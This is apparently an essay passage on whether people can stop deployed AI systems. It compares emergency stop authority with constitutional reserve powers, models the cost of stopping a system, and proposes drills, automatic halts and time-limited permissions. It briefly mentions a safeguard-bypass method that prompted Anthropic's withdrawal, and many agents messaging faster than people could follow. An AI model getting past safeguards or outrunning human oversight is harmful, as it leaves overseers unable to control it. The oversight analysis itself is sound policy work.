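A company that holds back a valuable AI system gives up income and may fall behind its rivals. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT 5.6 because the American government asked it to, then released it in July. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the government relied on voluntary agreements, not a law.

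The delay shows that a leading AI company will sometimes accept a setback it would rather avoid. But it was a mild test, because it was short and no customers yet depended on the model. It is also poor evidence that a government could make an unwilling company stop, since OpenAI had agreed to cooperate.

Anthropic's withdrawal in June was closer to an outside check, because the government gave the order and the company bore much of the cost. The government justified the order by pointing to a method of getting past the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and already known, and had caused no demonstrated harm. The company restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. As with Game and Lang, the side with the power to act also decided whether the evidence was good enough.

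Companies might find restraint easier if they all accepted it. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on shared checkpoints as AI systems become more capable. His counterparts at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day. But Perez points out that these plans concern how fast companies develop new systems and don't address how anyone would stop one already running.

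Some simple arithmetic shows why cost matters so much. Suppose that stopping a system costs its operator an amount *C*, that the failure would cause harm *H*, and that the operator would bear a share *s* of that harm. If a stop prevents the harm completely, an operator who considers only its own losses will stop the system when the probability of failure is above

*p* = *C* / (*sH*).

Suppose a failure would cause $1 billion of harm and stopping the system would cost $50 million. An operator who would bear all the harm stops the system once the probability of failure reaches 5 per cent. One who would bear only a fifth of it waits until the probability reaches 25 per cent. If the company comes to rely on the system so heavily that a stop costs $200 million, the second operator waits until failure is certain. These numbers are illustrative, and real managers also care about their reputations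 and about other people.

In this example, the right to stop has become too disruptive to use. This differs from ordinary desuetude because the right itself has not changed and no convention has formed against using it. The problem seems serious for emergency-only authority, because the arrangement encourages people to hand over more work and lose the skills they would need to take it back. Smaller interventions reduce *C*, as does keeping enough trained staff to run essential work by hand.

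Someone who could be fired for stopping an AI project also has to weigh that risk, as Kerr did when he feared that Whitlam would have him removed. An employee with this authority therefore needs some protection from the managers whose project they might stop.

### Where the comparison fails

A company can practise shutting down an AI agent, unlike Kerr, who could not practise dismissing Whitlam. It can switch the agent off during normal operations, check that everything connected to it has stopped, and see whether staff can do the work. Regular drills would maintain staff skills, expose unforeseen problems and make a real shutdown less dramatic. They would reveal less about whether managers would shut down a profitable system on uncertain evidence, because everyone knows a drill will soon be over.

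Designers can also make some stops automatic. Britain's Parliament dissolves after five years without anyone requesting it, and an AI system could similarly halt when it reaches a spending limit. Engineers and lawmakers have long experience with such safeguards. Perez notes that in 1893 the United States Congress was already requiring interstate railways to fit continuous brakes. He proposes a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping AI agents at every point where someone could halt them, with fallbacks in case the stop fails.

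Emergency authority over AI is much weaker than a reserve power because AI agents act so quickly. The crisis in Solomon Islands lasted 53 days, and even the Spanish coup gave the king most of a night to telephone his generals. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. No person could have read them all in time to consult a lawyer, issue a warning and wait for a reply. A governor-general can also remove a whole government by dismissing the prime minister, whereas halting agents in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, as Perez points out.

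### Is routine involvement safer?

Reserve powers are only a small part of how a parliamentary country controls its government. Ministers must answer parliament's questions, get its approval for bills and ask it for money each year, and the monarch or governor-general matters only when this ordinary control breaks down. Emergency-only authority over AI would put people in the monarch's position with no one exercising the routine control that parliament does.

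The budget is a particularly useful model because it does not depend on parliament noticing an emergency. The government runs out of money unless members vote for more. People could similarly give AI systems permission to operate for a limited period and renew it only after examining the results, so that a system would stop if nobody acted.

Renewal could become a formality. The research on approval fatigue suggests that asking people to approve more things can make them worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend pausing at carefully chosen points, rotating supervisors before their attention fades, and giving them work that maintains their skills. Oversight probably works better when people make a few decisions with enough time and knowledge than when they give hundreds of quick approvals.

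Herrmann objects to routine intervention. He argues that if users have to keep correcting a system, its owner should replace or reconfigure it, and that constant suspicion creates unnecessary work and worsens overall performance. But he also does not want people to wait for a disaster. In one of his examples, a factory operator receives an AI warning that a pump needs replacing. She keeps a spare ready and leaves the old pump running to see whether the prediction is right. This lets her learn how far to trust the system when a mistake would do little harm.

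His objection is strongest against making people approve individual actions, and much weaker against regular reviews of a system's performance. Gaube and colleagues separate these two jobs. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report, while other staff look for errors that build up across thousands of scans and have the system retrained.

Routine involvement therefore seems safer than a right to intervene only in emergencies for problems that develop over weeks or months, because people who are regularly involved can notice problems early and still know how to do the work. For failures that unfold in minutes, a regular review comes too late and a person with a stop button may be too slow, so people would have to decide beforehand what an AI system may spend, change or control without asking them.
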